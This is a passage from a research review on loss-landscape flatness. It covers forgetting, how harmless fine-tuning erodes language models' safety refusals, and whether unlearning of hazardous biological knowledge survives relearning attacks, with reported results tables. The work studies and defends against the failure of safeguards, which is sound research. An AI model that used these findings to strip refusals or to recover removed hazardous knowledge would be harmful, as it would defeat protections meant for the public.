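How the network learned the first task made the larger difference, as expected if the width of the first minimum matters. But curvature was probably not the only cause. Stable training also tended to produce smaller weights, which may have shortened the distance between the two solutions.

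Mirzadeh and colleagues also suggested treating the move to the second solution as a random vector relative to the first task's steep directions. If that were right, tolerance of noise would predict forgetting, because average curvature would determine both. But the move may not be random, since two tasks that use the same features are likely to need changes to the same sensitive weights.

Researchers then flattened the loss deliberately, as in *Make Continual Learning Stronger via C-Flat* (2024). The most direct test in language models is *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). Watts, Li and colleagues pretrained models of 20 to 150 million weights with either AdamW, a common version of Adam, or sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the loss at a nearby point where it is high instead of at the current weights. They then fine-tuned the models on five datasets,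 including code, mathematics and music, and measured how much the pretraining loss rose.

In a model with 60 million weights, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after pretraining with AdamW and 0.1 after sharpness-aware pretraining, which produced a flatter model. Both models had learned the code equally well, so the difference was not due to the flatter model learning less. The flatter model also forgot less when both started from the same pretraining loss. Higher learning rates during pretraining and a shorter decay at the end also reduced forgetting, even when they made the pretrained model slightly worse.

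The team then used sharpness-aware training for only the last stage of pretraining a model with a billion weights. It scored 42.9 on a set of general tests, compared with 43.2 for a model that had the usual last stage. Its scores fell 31% less than the other model's after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% less after fine-tuning on another and 35% less after fine-tuning on a dataset for following instructions. It showed no improvement over the other model after fine-tuning on music, and Watts and colleagues list the reason as an open question.

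They also measured the curvature along the path that fine-tuning took in the models with 60 million weights. The curvature was lower after sharpness-aware training, which accounts for the reduced forgetting better than a shorter path would. So in these models, flatness extended to directions chosen by a different objective. The same models also lost less when the researchers added Gaussian noise or rounded the weights. That is a separate finding, because a model could tolerate noise well and still be steep in the direction that a particular dataset requires, which may be what happened with music.

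The quadratic formula usually overestimated the damage, especially after long pretraining, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction. The experiments measured average loss and general test scores, which a rare behaviour such as refusal hardly affects.

### Safety behaviour after ordinary fine-tuning

Chat models keep refusing harmful requests under a wide range of random weight changes, but fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken their refusals. Recent explanations differ on whether safety training leaves a model sharp or flat.

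According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), safety depends on a small number of sharply curved directions. Fine-tuning may avoid these at first, but the curvature of the new loss gradually bends its path towards them. The paper derives a law in which the damage grows with the fourth power of training time. A simplified version shows where the power comes from. If the weights start with no movement in a sensitive direction and accelerate into it at a constant rate a, they have moved ½at² after time t. With curvature h in that direction, the damage is

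½h(½at²)² = ha²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time then multiplies the damage by 16. A model could therefore look safe after a short period of fine-tuning but deteriorate quickly as fine-tuning continues.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports the opposite geometry, with safety training making the model flatter than the baseline. It measures sharpness with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly small weight changes alter a model's output probabilities. The model still lost its safety behaviour after a few steps of harmless fine-tuning, to a similar degree whichever part of the dataset the researchers used. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of safety largely in place, but disrupts the later layers that turn it into a refusal.

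The two accounts can be reconciled, because a model can become flatter overall and still have a few steep directions that matter for refusal, like the network at the start of this section. Either way, low average sharpness was not enough to preserve the behaviour. However, *When Safety Routing Breaks* doesn't settle whether flatness helps at all. Testing that would require applying the same fine-tuning to two models that refuse equally well but differ in flatness.

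*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* found that the shape of the loss on harmful content also survives fine-tuning largely unchanged. The researchers used this to restore refusals with little loss of performance on the new task. If both papers are right, a trait can vanish from a model's behaviour while much of what produced it remains in the weights. This helps developers restore a good trait, but it is a problem when they want a dangerous ability to stay gone.

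### Can flatness make unlearning last?

Unlearning is training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Further training can bring the knowledge back. Here the trait that has to persist is the lack of an ability, and the later training is aimed directly at restoring that ability.

In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary unlearning with versions that also flatten the loss. One version averaged the unlearning objective over random weight noise, and another used sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains against a weight perturbation chosen to undo the unlearning. The table shows the share of wrong answers on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. Higher is better, and random guessing would give 0.75.

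| Unlearning method | Before retraining | Mild retraining | Longest retraining | Retraining on the most data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| With random noise | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Sharpness-aware | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

All three methods worked equally well before retraining. Preparing the model for random noise helped against mild retraining, but prevented only about a seventh of the loss in the longest run. Preparing it for a directed perturbation prevented about three-fifths of that loss. We would expect this from the calculation with steep directions, although the two methods may also have flattened the loss landscape by different amounts.

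Even the sharpness-aware model recovered most of the hazardous knowledge when retrained on the most data. Its protection covers only a small distance around the unlearned weights, and retraining can move the weights farther than that. Larger perturbations during training would extend this distance, but Fan and colleagues found that perturbations that were too large interfered with the unlearning itself.

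The sharpness-aware model also kept more of its unlearning after training on news, mathematics and film reviews, which were unrelated to the removed knowledge. That agrees with the results on forgetting. *SAUL* (2026) applies sharpness-aware training both to what a model should forget and to what it should keep. It states that stability under small weight changes does not by itself imply resistance to attempts to recover the removed knowledge.

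Flattening doesn't help in some cases. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) saw no improvement when they combined sharpness-aware training with unlearning methods that change only part of a model. Fan and colleagues had already noticed that a method confined to three layers resisted retraining less well, perhaps because retraining can use all the other layers.

Suslik and colleagues had more success by removing knowledge from the token embeddings, the vectors that represent words and parts of words, which earlier methods had left unchanged. They tested 18 topics, from Harry Potter to the Second World War, with four-choice questions. After retraining, a Llama model with eight billion weights reached only 35% accuracy with their full method, compared with 70% to 76% for earlier methods and 25% for guessing. Their result suggests that unlearning often fails to last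 because some of the knowledge is still in the model, and flattening the loss around the edited weights does not remove it.
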